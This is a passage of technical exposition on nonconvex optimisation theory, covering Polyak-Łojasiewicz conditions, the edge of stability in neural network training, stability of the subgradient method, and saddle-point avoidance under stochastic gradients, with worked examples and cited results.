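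Solving the model less accurately can remove the problem. Rebjock and Boumal prove that if each step minimises the model only along the gradient direction, the iterates converge linearly to a single minimum in a PL valley. Practical trust-region methods usually use a truncated conjugate gradient solver, which starts with that step and then improves it. Zeng, Milzarek and colleagues (2026) report in *A MINRES-based Linesearch Algorithm for Nonconvex Optimization with Non-positive Curvature Detection* that Rebjock and Boumal have since proved superlinear convergence for this version, meaning that the error shrinks by ever larger factors. Zeng and colleagues prove superlinear convergence for their own Newton-type method, which can also avoid strict saddles.

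### How restrictive PL is on the whole space

So far, PL has had to hold only near the minima. Many convergence theorems assume that it holds everywhere, which severely restricts the valley's shape. In *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, Ben Nejma (2025) proved that a C² function satisfying PL on the whole space has only one minimum if its set of minima is bounded. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had already published the result in a blog post.

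The proof follows gradient flow from every point of the space to its limit. Under PL, every path has finite length and the limit depends continuously on the starting point, so the flow continuously shrinks the whole space onto the set of minima. Since the space has no holes, the set of minima has none either. Because f is C², the set is also a smooth curve or surface without edges. A bounded set of this kind, such as a circle or a sphere, encloses a hole unless it is a single point, so the set of minima must be either a single point or unbounded.

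Ben Nejma shows that each assumption is necessary:

- ½dist(x, [0, 1])² satisfies PL everywhere and has a whole interval of minima, but its second derivative jumps at 0 and 1.
- (y − g(x))² satisfies PL everywhere for any C² function g, and its minima form the curve y = g(x), which is unbounded.
- The squared distance to a circle can be altered near the centre to give a smooth function with a ring of minima, but PL then holds only outside a disc around the centre.

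*Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, April 2026) describes all infinitely differentiable functions that satisfy PL on the whole space. Each has the form f\* + ‖φ(x)‖², where φ is a smooth map whose derivative has full rank everywhere. The minima form a single connected set that can shrink continuously to a point within itself. If the set has dimension two or less, a smooth change of coordinates turns f into a sum of squares plus a constant. In dimension three or higher, the set can have a more exotic shape for which no such change exists.

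The valley xy = 1 fails this test because it has two separate branches. Here the saddle at the origin already shows that PL cannot hold everywhere, but a function can fail even if all its stationary points are global minima. Boumal and colleagues give the example

(x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)²

Its only stationary points are the minima at (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Since these are not connected, the function cannot satisfy PL everywhere.

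*Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Sontag, 2026) obtains the same least-squares form under a weaker condition. When the function value is close to its minimum, the gradient must still be as large as PL requires. At higher values, the gradient only has to exceed a positive amount that depends on the function value. The weaker condition covers a standard form of logistic regression and a classic problem in control theory, neither of which satisfies PL globally.

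### The evidence for local PL in neural networks

Karimi and colleagues point out that PL cannot hold everywhere for the standard training objectives of neural networks, because these have stationary points that are not global minima. However, there is good reason to expect it near the zero-error points. If the equations that define zero error are independent at such a point, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights has full rank, and a bound in the paper by Boumal and colleagues gives PL nearby. The independence that gives the valley its dimension therefore also makes its walls steep enough for PL. The constant μ is about the square of the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how close the equations are to being dependent.

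Researchers have proved more specific results for several kinds of network. According to Karimi and colleagues, the early proofs required very wide layers, squared error and a network able to fit its data exactly, but later work has relaxed all three assumptions. They conclude that local versions of PL may help explain why gradient methods train networks successfully. These theorems cover particular classes of network, so they don't establish how large μ and the PL region are in a typical training run.

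Local PL can fail if the equations are dependent. Suppose the two-weight network has to output zero instead of its input, so that f = ½(xy)². PL then fails at the origin, as it does for x²y². Gradient flow from (0.1, 0.1) converges to the origin, but the weights take 4,950 units of time to shrink to 0.01. By contrast, near (1, 1) in the valley xy = 1, the error falls to a tenth of its initial value in little more than one unit of time.

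## A minimum too sharp for the step size

In the valley xy = 1, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 ends at almost the same minimum as gradient flow. With larger steps, the iterates can no longer stay near some of the minima. Whether they can stay near a given minimum depends on the step size η and the minimum's sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there.

### The threshold 2/η

On ½ax² with a > 0, the gradient is ax, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If a is below 1/η, the iterates approach the minimum from one side. If a is between 1/η and 2/η, they overshoot the minimum at every step but still get closer to it. If a is exactly 2/η, they alternate between x and −x forever. If a is above 2/η, they move further from the minimum at every step.

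On a quadratic function of several variables, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum along each eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. With η = 0.09, the two factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and gradient descent converges. With η = 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89, and it diverges along the first eigenvector while converging along the second.

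The same factors apply near a minimum of any smooth function. If the sharpness is above 2/η, small displacements grow along at least one direction, as they do at a strict saddle. Muşat and Boumal's argument for saddles then also applies, so for almost every fixed step size, gradient descent converges to such minima only from a set of starting points with zero volume.

Backtracking avoids this problem because it rejects steps that would raise f, so the stability result of Bensaid and colleagues holds however sharp the isolated minimum is.

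### Leaving a minimum of the valley

At a minimum (x, y) of f = ½(xy − 1)², the sharpness is x² + y². It is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it equals 2, and it grows without limit along the valley. Gradient flow from (2, 0.1) ends near (2.056, 0.486), where the sharpness is 4.46. Gradient descent can settle at this minimum with η = 0.4, for which the threshold is 5, but not with η = 0.5, for which the threshold is 4.

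Suppose gradient descent starts close by, at (2.06, 0.49). With η = 0.4, it ends at about (2.059, 0.486). With η = 0.5, the error xy − 1 changes sign and grows by about a quarter at each step, until the iterates have moved to a flatter part of the valley:

| Step | xy − 1 | f | Sharpness where gradient flow would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.00004 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.003 | 4.46 |
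| 15 | −0.218 | 0.024 | 4.39 |
| 21 | −0.408 | 0.083 | 3.91 |
| 25 | −0.225 | 0.025 | 3.59 |
| 30 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 3.53 |

The last column shows why the iterates move. Gradient flow from each iterate would end at a matching minimum, the one with the same x² − y². Gradient descent shrinks x² − y², faster when the oscillation is larger, and this makes the matching minimum flatter. The sharpness of the matching minimum first falls below 4 at step 21. The oscillation then dies out, and the iterates converge to a point near (1.79, 0.56), with sharpness 3.52. On the way, f rises to almost 1,900 times its starting value.

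According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), work from 2023 showed that the sharpness of the gradient flow solution falls steadily in this way for scalar networks, of which the valley is the simplest case.

### The assumptions of convergence stability that fail

The run in the table meets two of the three conditions that Deng and colleagues impose on a method. Its limit is a stationary point, and f is lower there than at the start. But f rises by 0.083 on the way, so the run violates the third condition, the path bound, for any λ below 0.083.

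No minimum in the valley is convergence-stable, so an isolated minimum gives a better test. The double well ¼(x² − 1)² has second derivative 2 at x = 1, so this minimum repels gradient descent when the step size η is above 1. With η = 1.1, iterates that start near 1 move away from it and end up alternating between about 1.116 and 0.815. They stay between 0.6 and 1.4, the interval that the fence argument gave for this minimum, and they satisfy the path bound with λ = 0.03.

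The other two conditions fail here. The slope is about 0.274 in absolute value at both points of the cycle, so neither point is δ-stationary for small δ. Both points also have a higher value of f than a starting point such as 1.01. The minimum is still convergence-stable, but the definition does not cover gradient descent with this step size.

*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses the cycle for this function and proves that the second derivative is above the threshold at one of its two points and below it at the other. With η = 1.1, the threshold is 1.82, and the second derivatives are 2.74 and 0.99. The cycle is stable for step sizes between 1 and √5 − 1, or about 1.236. In that range, gradient descent oscillates around a point without ever converging.

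### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks by full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from all the training data at every step, and measured the sharpness along the way. They found that the sharpness almost never stays below 2/η at practical step sizes.

In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost all of training but stayed below the threshold of 600. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The iterates then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, as they would on a quadratic function. About 215 steps later, the training loss (the error on the training data) spiked.

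The loss began falling again, with frequent small rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. On a quadratic function, the iterates would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They found it in eleven network designs, each with two loss functions, and in a Transformer language model, deep linear networks and three standard image classifiers.

The step size had been limiting the sharpness. When the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

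Avoiding this regime would make training very slow. On one of the standard classifiers, a VGG network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along a close approximation to gradient flow. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

Adjusting the step size to the current sharpness did not help either. Cohen and colleagues set it to 1/sharpness, a textbook choice that lowers the loss at every step. Keeping the step size fixed at its initial value worked much better, even though it often raised the loss.

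Progressive sharpening is weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises. The 2/η rule applies only to full-batch training, since the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value when each step uses a random sample of the data.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

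Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the iterates do not diverge. Let S(w) be the sharpness at w, and u the top eigenvector of the Hessian. If the iterate is displaced from w by a distance z along u, the gradient there is approximately

∇f(w) + zS(w)u + ½z²∇S(w)

The second term makes the iterate jump across the valley at every step, which flips the sign of z, so this term nearly cancels over two steps. The third term contains z², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent moves against it, towards lower sharpness. A quadratic approximation to f misses this effect because its sharpness is constant.

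Let s be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues approximate one step by

z becomes −(1 + ηs)z

s becomes s + η(α − ½βz²)

The number α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. These two equations produce a repeating cycle:

1. While z is small, the sharpness rises steadily past the threshold.
2. Once s is positive, the oscillation z grows exponentially.
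3. When |z| exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When s is negative, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

The gradient is zero on the floor of the valley xy = 1, so α is zero too. Nothing pushes the sharpness back up, so the run in the table settled at a minimum. In a network that is still learning, α is usually positive and the cycle repeats.

Over many steps, gradient descent approximately minimises f subject to the sharpness being at most 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to this constrained path for a limited number of steps, assuming progressive sharpening and only one eigenvalue above the threshold. They tested the prediction on two image classifiers and a small Transformer, all trained with squared error. Gradient descent stayed close to the constrained path throughout training, while gradient flow moved steadily away.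 After a few cycles, the oscillation settled at the predicted size √(2α/β).

The mechanism works only if the sharpness can fall in some direction. On x² + x⁴, the second derivative is lowest at the minimum. With a step size η above 1, gradient descent diverges from every start except the minimum.

### Averaging out the oscillation

Several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together, and the oscillations then interact in complicated and often chaotic ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict only the average path. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, they replace z² by its average σ² and get

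dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

They choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at exactly 2/η:

σ² = −2∇f(w)·∇S(w) / ‖∇S(w)‖²

This equation defines the central flow, which is gradient flow without the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, σ² is set to zero and the path leaves the edge. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix replaces σ².

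The double well shows how accurate the averaging can be. With η = 1.1, the second derivative equals the threshold at x ≈ 0.969 and would exceed it closer to the minimum at 1. The central flow therefore stops at 0.969, with σ ≈ 0.142. The true cycle has its midpoint at 0.965, with its two points 0.151 on either side. The average of the iterates is close to a point where the slope of f is about −0.06, and it never reaches the minimum.

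The central flow also predicts the average loss, which is higher than the loss at the average position because the iterates are on the valley walls. The difference is σ²/η when one eigenvalue is at the threshold. In the double well, the predicted average loss is 0.019 and the true value is 0.022. The loss along the central flow never rises, so the short-term rises in the training loss come from the oscillation.

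In a larger test, Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained a vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout, and the flow correctly predicted the variance of the oscillation along each eigenvector. Similar tests succeeded on several other network designs.

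The derivation of the central flow is informal, and its predictions get worse as the step size grows. Large loss spikes and higher-order terms also cause errors, more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents another continuous model, which reproduces the individual loss spikes and the sharpness oscillations that the central flow averages out.

### Momentum and adaptive step sizes

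Momentum methods add part of the previous step to the current one, which changes the threshold. If β now stands for the fraction they keep, Cohen and colleagues give the highest sharpness at which each method is stable on a quadratic function:

| Method | Threshold | With β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 2/η |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 3.8/η |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | about 1.36/η |

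With η = 0.5, the sharpness threshold is 7.6 for Polyak momentum and about 2.7 for Nesterov momentum, so Polyak momentum could settle at the minimum near (2.056, 0.486) but Nesterov momentum could not. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness rose to each method's threshold and then levelled off.

RMSProp divides each coordinate of the gradient by √ν, where ν is a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient. Its stability depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling, and without momentum the threshold is again 2/η. Adam adds momentum, but gives the newest gradient a weight of 1 − β. At β = 0.9, each gradient therefore contributes a tenth as much as in Polyak momentum, which raises the threshold from 3.8/η to 38/η. This calculation treats the rescaling as fixed, although it changes during training.

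Cohen, Damian and colleagues study a simpler version of RMSProp with one ν for all coordinates, so its actual step size is η/√ν. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, which increases ν and shortens the steps. At the edge of stability, the step size therefore stays close to 2/S(w), the longest stable step at the current point. The setting η controls how strongly the oscillation pushes the iterates towards flatter regions, where longer steps become possible, but it no longer fixes a maximum sharpness.

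If ν contains only the latest gradient, every step has length η. The method therefore cannot converge to a minimum by taking ever shorter steps, and can end up jumping between two points on opposite sides of the minimum, each about η/2 away.

Recent measurements show that the simple thresholds are only approximate for these methods. *The Road Taken* (2026) trained the same kind of network with five full-batch methods, including Adam and AdaGrad, and found that deviations from the predicted thresholds differed systematically between methods. A revised formula with two correction factors removed most of the differences. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) also adds a correction, which depends on how the method combines past gradients.

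### The step size as a selector among minima

A fixed step size η rules out every minimum with sharpness above 2/η. On the positive branch of the valley xy = 1, a step size of 0.5 leaves only the minima with x between about 0.52 and 1.93. If η exceeds 1, every minimum in the valley repels the iterates.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, calculated exactly when gradient descent still converges to some minimum of this function. From almost every start (x, y), it does so if η is below the smaller of 1 and

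8 / (x² + y² + √((x² + y²)² − 16(xy − 1)))

Above that value, gradient descent does not converge to any minimum from almost every starting point. At a minimum with sharpness S, the formula reduces to 4/S, twice the step size at which that minimum becomes unstable. If gradient descent starts near the minimum at (2.056, 0.486), it can settle there when η is below 0.448. When η is between 0.448 and about 0.896, it leaves and ends at a flatter minimum. Above that range, it usually fails to converge.

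In a network, the selection continues throughout training. Shortening the step late in the run lets the sharpness rise again, as it did in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, so the final model depends on the whole schedule of step sizes.

This selection does not always improve accuracy on new data. In the valley xy = 1 it makes no difference, since all the minima represent the same model. Damian and colleagues found that longer steps gave better accuracy on new data in a standard setting, and suggested that lower sharpness may be the reason. Cohen and colleagues explicitly made no claim that lower sharpness improves accuracy on new data.

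Near the largest step size that allows convergence, predicting which minimum gradient descent will reach becomes impossible in practice. With η = 0.2, the boundary between starting points that converge and those that don't passes through a point near (4.47, 0.22). Liang and Montúfar proved that starting points in any small disc around this point lead to minima with sharpness throughout the range from 2 to 10. A random starting point has a positive probability of leading to each part of that range. Earlier work had linked large steps to flat minima where x and y are nearly equal, but that simple pattern does not hold here.

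This happens because one step of gradient descent stretches and folds the plane. Part of the plane lands on top of itself three times, so points from different places end up next to each other. Repeated folding mixes the starting points near the boundary ever more finely.

Without regularisation, this boundary is a smooth curve, apart from a set of starting points with zero area. Adding a penalty on x² + y² leaves only two minima, but Liang and Montúfar proved that for a range of penalties the boundary becomes a fractal. In suitable coordinates, it consists of three smaller copies of itself. Gradient descent converges to either the minimum nearer its starting point or the farther one, and near infinitely many points of the boundary, some starting points lead to each minimum. With short enough steps, it always reaches the nearer one.

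Liang and Montúfar estimate the boundary's dimension as 1.249 in one example, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. At that dimension, halving the uncertainty about the starting point reduces the share of starts with an unpredictable outcome by only about 40%, rather than the 50% expected for a smooth boundary.

They found similar behaviour in a three-layer network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 images. At moderate step sizes, the final sharpness was close to 2/η and changed smoothly with η. At larger step sizes, a slight change in η could move the final sharpness to almost any value below 2/η. Training with Polyak momentum also showed two regimes, but at small step sizes the final sharpness clustered away from the predicted threshold. When they added a penalty on the weights and varied the starting point, the starts that led to a low loss, a poor solution or divergence formed fractal patterns.

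## Nonsmooth minima under the subgradient method

Near a smooth minimum, the gradient shrinks, and so do the steps of gradient descent. The slope of |x|, however, keeps a magnitude of 1 right up to the minimum. The sharpness there is in effect infinite, so no step size η keeps it below the 2/η threshold, and an optimiser with a constant step size can at best stay nearby.

### Steps that do not shrink

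A function has no gradient at a kink, so the optimiser uses a subgradient instead. A Clarke subgradient of f at x is any weighted average of limits of gradients at points approaching x. Where f is continuously differentiable, the gradient is the only subgradient. The subgradients of |x| at 0 are all the numbers from −1 to 1. In this section, a point is stationary if zero is a subgradient there.

The subgradient method picks any subgradient s at the current point and takes the step

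x ← x − ηs

Shor proposed it in 1961 for piecewise linear convex functions, as Lai (2024), in *Stability of first-order methods in tame optimization*, recounts.

On |x| with η = 0.1, a run from 0.25 goes to 0.15 and 0.05, then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever. The slope has absolute value 1 at both points, so neither is δ-stationary for any δ below 1. A run from 0.01 alternates between 0.01 and −0.09, so every second iterate has a higher function value than the starting point.

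The origin is convergence-stable because it is an isolated minimum of a piecewise analytic function, but these runs violate two of the conditions that convergence stability places on a method. Subgradient methods are permitted if their steps are small enough, but on |x| this must mean steps that shrink towards zero. A smaller constant step brings the iterates closer to the origin, but the slope still has magnitude 1 unless an iterate lands exactly there.

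If a function is convex and none of its subgradients is longer than c, a classical bound guarantees that its value at the iterates keeps returning to within about c²η/2 of the minimum. For |x| with η = 0.1, this bound is 0.05, which equals the error in the run from 0.25.

### Stability for all small steps

Josz and Lai (2022), in *Lyapunov stability of the subgradient method with constant step size*, adapt Lyapunov stability to this behaviour. A point x\* is stable in their sense if the following holds:

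for every ε > 0 there are r > 0 and a largest step size η₀ > 0 such that, for every constant step size up to η₀ and every start within r of x\*, all iterates stay within ε of x\*.

Under the definition, the permitted step size can depend on ε. For |x|, setting r = η₀ = ε is enough, because each step either moves the iterate closer to the origin or leaves it within η of the origin.

Josz and Lai proved two results for functions that are locally Lipschitz and semi-algebraic. A function is locally Lipschitz if, near each point, its value changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. It is semi-algebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph.

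- Every stable point is a local minimum.
- Every strict local minimum is stable.

Both proofs use the fact that for small η, the iterates stay close to a path of subgradient flow for any fixed length of time. The second proof uses the connected region around x\* where f is below a level slightly above f(x\*). This region is small if x\* is a strict minimum. Over the fixed period, the path stays inside the region and f falls along it by at least a fixed amount, unless f is already well below the level. If η is small enough, the gap between the iterates and the path is too small to undo this drop, so the iterates are back in the region at the end of the period and the argument repeats.

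The radius r may have to be smaller than ε. Lai gives the example

f(x, y) = max{−18x² + 12|y|, 6x² + 3|y|}

The origin is a strict minimum. From a point just above (0.3, 0.24), a step moves the iterate about 10.8η to the right and 12η down. The step lowers f but takes the iterate further from the origin, however small η is.

### Stable points and minima outside this class

Neither result holds for all locally Lipschitz functions. As in the smooth example of Absil and Kurdyka, the origin is not a minimum of the function x² sin(1/x), with value 0 at the origin, but Lai proves that it is stable. The function's positive stationary points include a maximum at about 0.132, a minimum at 0.092 and a maximum at 0.071. For |x| up to ½ no subgradient exceeds 2 in size, so with η = 0.01 no step is longer than 0.02. An iterate that moves right past 0.092 therefore lands in the well between the two maxima,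 and its steps are too short to leave. Iterates that move left past −0.092 similarly stay in a well between −0.234 and −0.092. Every run that starts within 0.092 of the origin therefore stays within 0.234 of it. For smaller ε, the same argument works with shorter steps and smaller wells closer to the origin.

Rockafellar constructed a function whose local minima are not stable. Its slope is 1 on a set A and −1 elsewhere, where both A and its complement have positive measure in every interval. The function has local minima in every interval, but every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient at every point. The method may therefore choose −1 at each step and move right by η indefinitely. Adding |x − x\*|/2 makes a local minimum x\* strict, but the method can still move away from it by η/2 per step.

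Neither construction is possible with a semi-algebraic function. For these functions, the two results leave open only whether non-strict local minima are stable. Those minima are stable if the gradient is locally Lipschitz, by the argument of Absil and colleagues, but can be unstable otherwise.

### How a valley expels the iterates

Replace the square in the valley function by an absolute value:

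f(x, y) = |xy − 1|

The minima are still the points where xy = 1. Away from this curve, the gradient is (y, x) or (−y, −x), and in both cases one step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η². With the squared error, the factor was 1 − η²(1 − xy)², which tends to 1 as the iterates settle. Here the iterates keep jumping across the curve, and x² − y² keeps shrinking.

With η = 0.1, a run from (2, 0.51) starts with x² − y² = 3.74. This difference falls to 1.37 after 100 steps, matching the minimum at (1.38, 0.73), and to 0.18 after 300 steps, matching (1.05, 0.96). Halving η makes the drift four times slower per step but does not stop it. The minimum at (2, 0.5) is therefore unstable, although subgradient flow from nearby reaches the valley and stops. The minimum at (1, 1) is stable even though it is not strict, because x² − y² shrinks towards 0, its value at (1, 1), and small steps keep xy close to 1.

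Josz and Lai (2022), in *Sufficient conditions for instability of the subgradient method with constant step size*, prove a general theorem of this kind. They assume that the stationary points near x\* form a smooth curve or surface S, and that there is a Chetaev function, which is a continuous C that increases at every step while the iterates are near x\* but not on S. Near (2, 0.5), y² − x² is such a function. If C grows by at least a fixed amount per step, the iterates must leave a small ball around x\*, because C is continuous and therefore bounded there.

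In other cases the increase in C depends on the distance to S and could fade as the iterates approach it. The theorem then needs two more conditions to keep the iterates away from S:

- **Metric subregularity with an exponent θ above 1:** the distance to S is at most a constant times the θ-th power of the length of the shortest subgradient. Close to S, the slope is then far larger than the distance, so a step overshoots.
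- **The Verdier condition:** the part of each subgradient that points along S is at most a constant times the distance to S. The large part of the step therefore goes across the valley and not along it.

The distance to S then cannot tend to zero, so C would grow without limit if the iterates stayed near x\*. The point x\* is therefore strongly unstable, meaning that for all but finitely many step sizes, almost every run that starts in some fixed ball around x\* leaves that ball at least once.

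The function |xy|^(3/2) shows that a valley can drive the iterates away from a minimum even when the gradient is continuous. Near one of its minima, (1, 0), the slope across the valley is about 1.5√|y|, which is much larger than |y| when y is small. With η = 0.1, y soon alternates between about 0.0056 and −0.0056, and each step lowers x by about 0.00006. x takes about 59,000 steps to fall from 1 to 0.5, and halving η makes this 16 times longer.

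The Verdier condition fails at the origin for max{−x² + 2y, |y|}, whose minima near the origin lie on the x-axis. At (0.01, 0.0001), one subgradient is (−0.02, 2). Its component along the x-axis has size 0.02, which is 200 times the point's distance from the axis. This ratio grows without limit as the point approaches the origin along the curve y = x².

### Bad minima that the method leaves

This instability can be useful in applications. Josz and Lai show that, even without added noise, the subgradient method leaves some spurious minima, which are local minima that are not global.

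Their first example is a network that turns inputs (a, b) into w₃ max(0, w₁a + w₂b). It has to output 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 1), and f is the sum of the absolute errors. The weights (1, 1, 0) are a spurious minimum with error 1, while (−1, 1, 1) fits both examples exactly. Near the spurious minimum,

f = 1 + w₂(|w₃| − w₃) + w₁|w₃|

Each step lowers w₁ by η|w₃|. The slope in w₃ is about 1 on the positive side and −3 on the negative side, so w₃ keeps jumping across zero. With η = 0.1, w₃ can go through 0.05, −0.05, 0.25 and 0.15, while w₁ falls by about 0.05. In five runs started very close to the spurious minimum, all the iterates moved away and the error settled near zero. The printed proof uses exponent 1 for metric subregularity, but the theorem requires an exponent greater than 1. This is easy to fix because the slope near the valley is bounded away from zero, so any larger exponent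 also works.

The second example is robust principal component analysis, which splits a data matrix M into a low-rank matrix XYᵀ and a sparse remainder. The function to minimise is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of XYᵀ − M. For a surveillance video, the low-rank matrix should be the background and the remainder the moving objects. If X and Y have r columns and M is nonzero but has at least r zero rows, the function has spurious minima with Y = 0. In the video, zero rows come from pixels that lack one of the three primary colours in every frame.

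At such a minimum the background is blank and the method detects no moving objects. The calculation for |xy − 1| carries over to matrices. Near the minimum, the sum of the squared entries of Y minus that of X grows by at least a fixed amount per step. Josz and Lai tested this on a 62,400 × 3,417 matrix with r = 10. All five runs started near a spurious minimum, left it, and settled at a lower value, where the method detected all the moving objects.

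A run that leaves one minimum can still end up near other stationary points. Lai proves that if a locally Lipschitz semi-algebraic function tends to infinity in every direction, then runs from any bounded set of starts eventually stay within ε of the set of stationary points, if η is small enough. The theorem also covers momentum methods and extends to all functions definable on bounded regions.

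### What replaces the strict saddle

For saddles with kinks, a natural definition would call a stationary point a strict saddle if f falls quadratically along some direction in which its slope is zero. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, show that this is not enough for avoidance. Their example is

f(x, y) = (|x| + |y|)² − 2x²

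On the x-axis f equals −x², so the origin meets the definition. But f has a kink along the y-axis, where it equals y². The kink pulls nearby points onto the y-axis, and they then move along it to the origin. Subgradient flow converges to the origin from every start with |y| > (1 + √2)|x|, a region covering a quarter of the plane. The subgradient method with η = 0.1 also converges there from every start with |x| ≤ |y|/4.

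The kinks are not essential. Davis and Drusvyatskiy smooth f by taking its Moreau envelope, whose value at a point p is the lowest value of f(z) + ‖z − p‖²/(2μ) over all z. The envelope has a continuous gradient. With μ = 1/8, it equals

4x² + 0.8y² where |x| ≤ |y|/5

4y² − (4/3)x² where |y| ≤ |x|/3

In the first region, gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies x by 0.2 and y by 0.84 at each step. The iterates therefore stay in that region, which covers about an eighth of the plane, and converge to the origin, even though f curves downwards along the x-axis and η is below 1/L. Muşat and Boumal's theorem does not rule this out because it assumes continuous second derivatives. Here the second derivative in the x direction is 8 in the first region and −8/3 in the other, and the two regions meet at the origin.

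Davis and Drusvyatskiy contrast this with |x| − y², which also has a kink along the y-axis. The slope off the axis is at least 1, and on the axis the function is the smooth curve −y². They call the y-axis in this example an active manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface through the stationary point such that f is smooth along it and the slope at nearby points off it stays above some positive number. An active strict saddle is a stationary point on an active manifold along which f curves downwards in some direction. The y-axis is not an active manifold in the first example, because the slope beside it tends to zero towards the origin.

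The proximal point method shows why this definition works. On |x| − y² with η = 0.1, each step moves x towards zero by 0.1, or to zero if x is already within 0.1 of it, and multiplies y by 1.25. The iterates reach the y-axis after finitely many steps and then move along it as on a smooth function, so the centre-stable manifold theorem applies. Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that versions of the proximal point and proximal gradient methods that go only part of the way at each step avoid active strict saddles from almost every starting point. They assume that f is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² makes it convex.

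They also show that active strict saddles are typical. If f is weakly convex and semi-algebraic, then for almost every vector v, each stationary point of f(x) − vᵀx is either a local minimum or an active strict saddle. Subtracting almost any small linear term therefore removes the bad behaviour of their first example, but changes that keep a problem's structure may not remove such behaviour. For example, the problem behind the earlier NP-hardness result is to minimise yᵀMy over vectors y with no negative entries, and there the origin has no active manifold, whatever the matrix M.

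## Stationary points under stochastic gradients

An exact gradient of a neural network's error needs a pass through all the training data, so training usually relies on estimates. If f is the average of the errors f₁, …, f_M on M examples, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the step

x ← x − η∇fᵢ(x)

with a fresh random i each time. In practice, i usually stands for a batch of examples. The average of ∇fᵢ(x) over all i is ∇f(x), so each step is a gradient descent step plus noise with mean zero.

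The effect of this noise at a stationary point depends on whether the noise persists there. Suppose the two examples have errors ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². Then f has its minimum at 0, where the two gradients are −1 and 1, so an iterate that lands on 0 leaves at the next step. If the errors are ½x² and 1.5x², the minimum is still at 0, but both gradients vanish there and the iterate stays. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction between saddles in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* and find that saddles where the noise vanishes are much harder to leave.

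### Persistent noise at a saddle

Gradient descent started exactly at the saddle of x² − y² never moves. With noise of ±0.01 added to each coordinate of the gradient and a step size of η = 0.1, |y| typically reaches 1 after about 36 steps. Stochastic gradient descent escapes saddles in much the same way as perturbed gradient descent, except that its noise comes from the data.

If the step sizes shrink, the noise in each step shrinks too, and it is less obvious that the iterates must leave a saddle point. Along a direction in which f is −½y², step k multiplies y by 1 + ηₖ and adds ηₖ times a random number. Dividing y by the product of these factors so far gives the starting value plus a weighted sum of the random numbers. If the step sizes have an infinite sum, the product grows without bound, so y can tend to zero only if the weighted sum cancels the starting value exactly in the limit. This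 has probability zero if the random numbers are independent and do not themselves shrink.

Robin Pemantle proved a general version in 1990 for saddles whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue. Such saddles are isolated, which leaves out the line of saddles of x² − y² in three variables. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, extended the result to connected sets of strict saddles. They assume that:

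- the noise is bounded, has mean zero, and pushes in every direction with at least some fixed average strength;
- the step size at step n is proportional to 1/nᵖ, with p above 0 and at most 1;
- the saddles form a smooth set along which the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero;
- f and its gradient are Lipschitz continuous, and f has no nearly flat regions at infinity.

SGD then has zero probability of converging to the set, whatever the starting point. The theorems on gradient descent need a random start, but here the noise makes one unnecessary. The conditions on f are restrictive and exclude even x², which is not Lipschitz on the whole real line. Under the same conditions, Mertikopoulos and colleagues also prove that the iterates stay bounded and approach a connected set of stationary points on which f is constant.

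### Why constant steps do not settle

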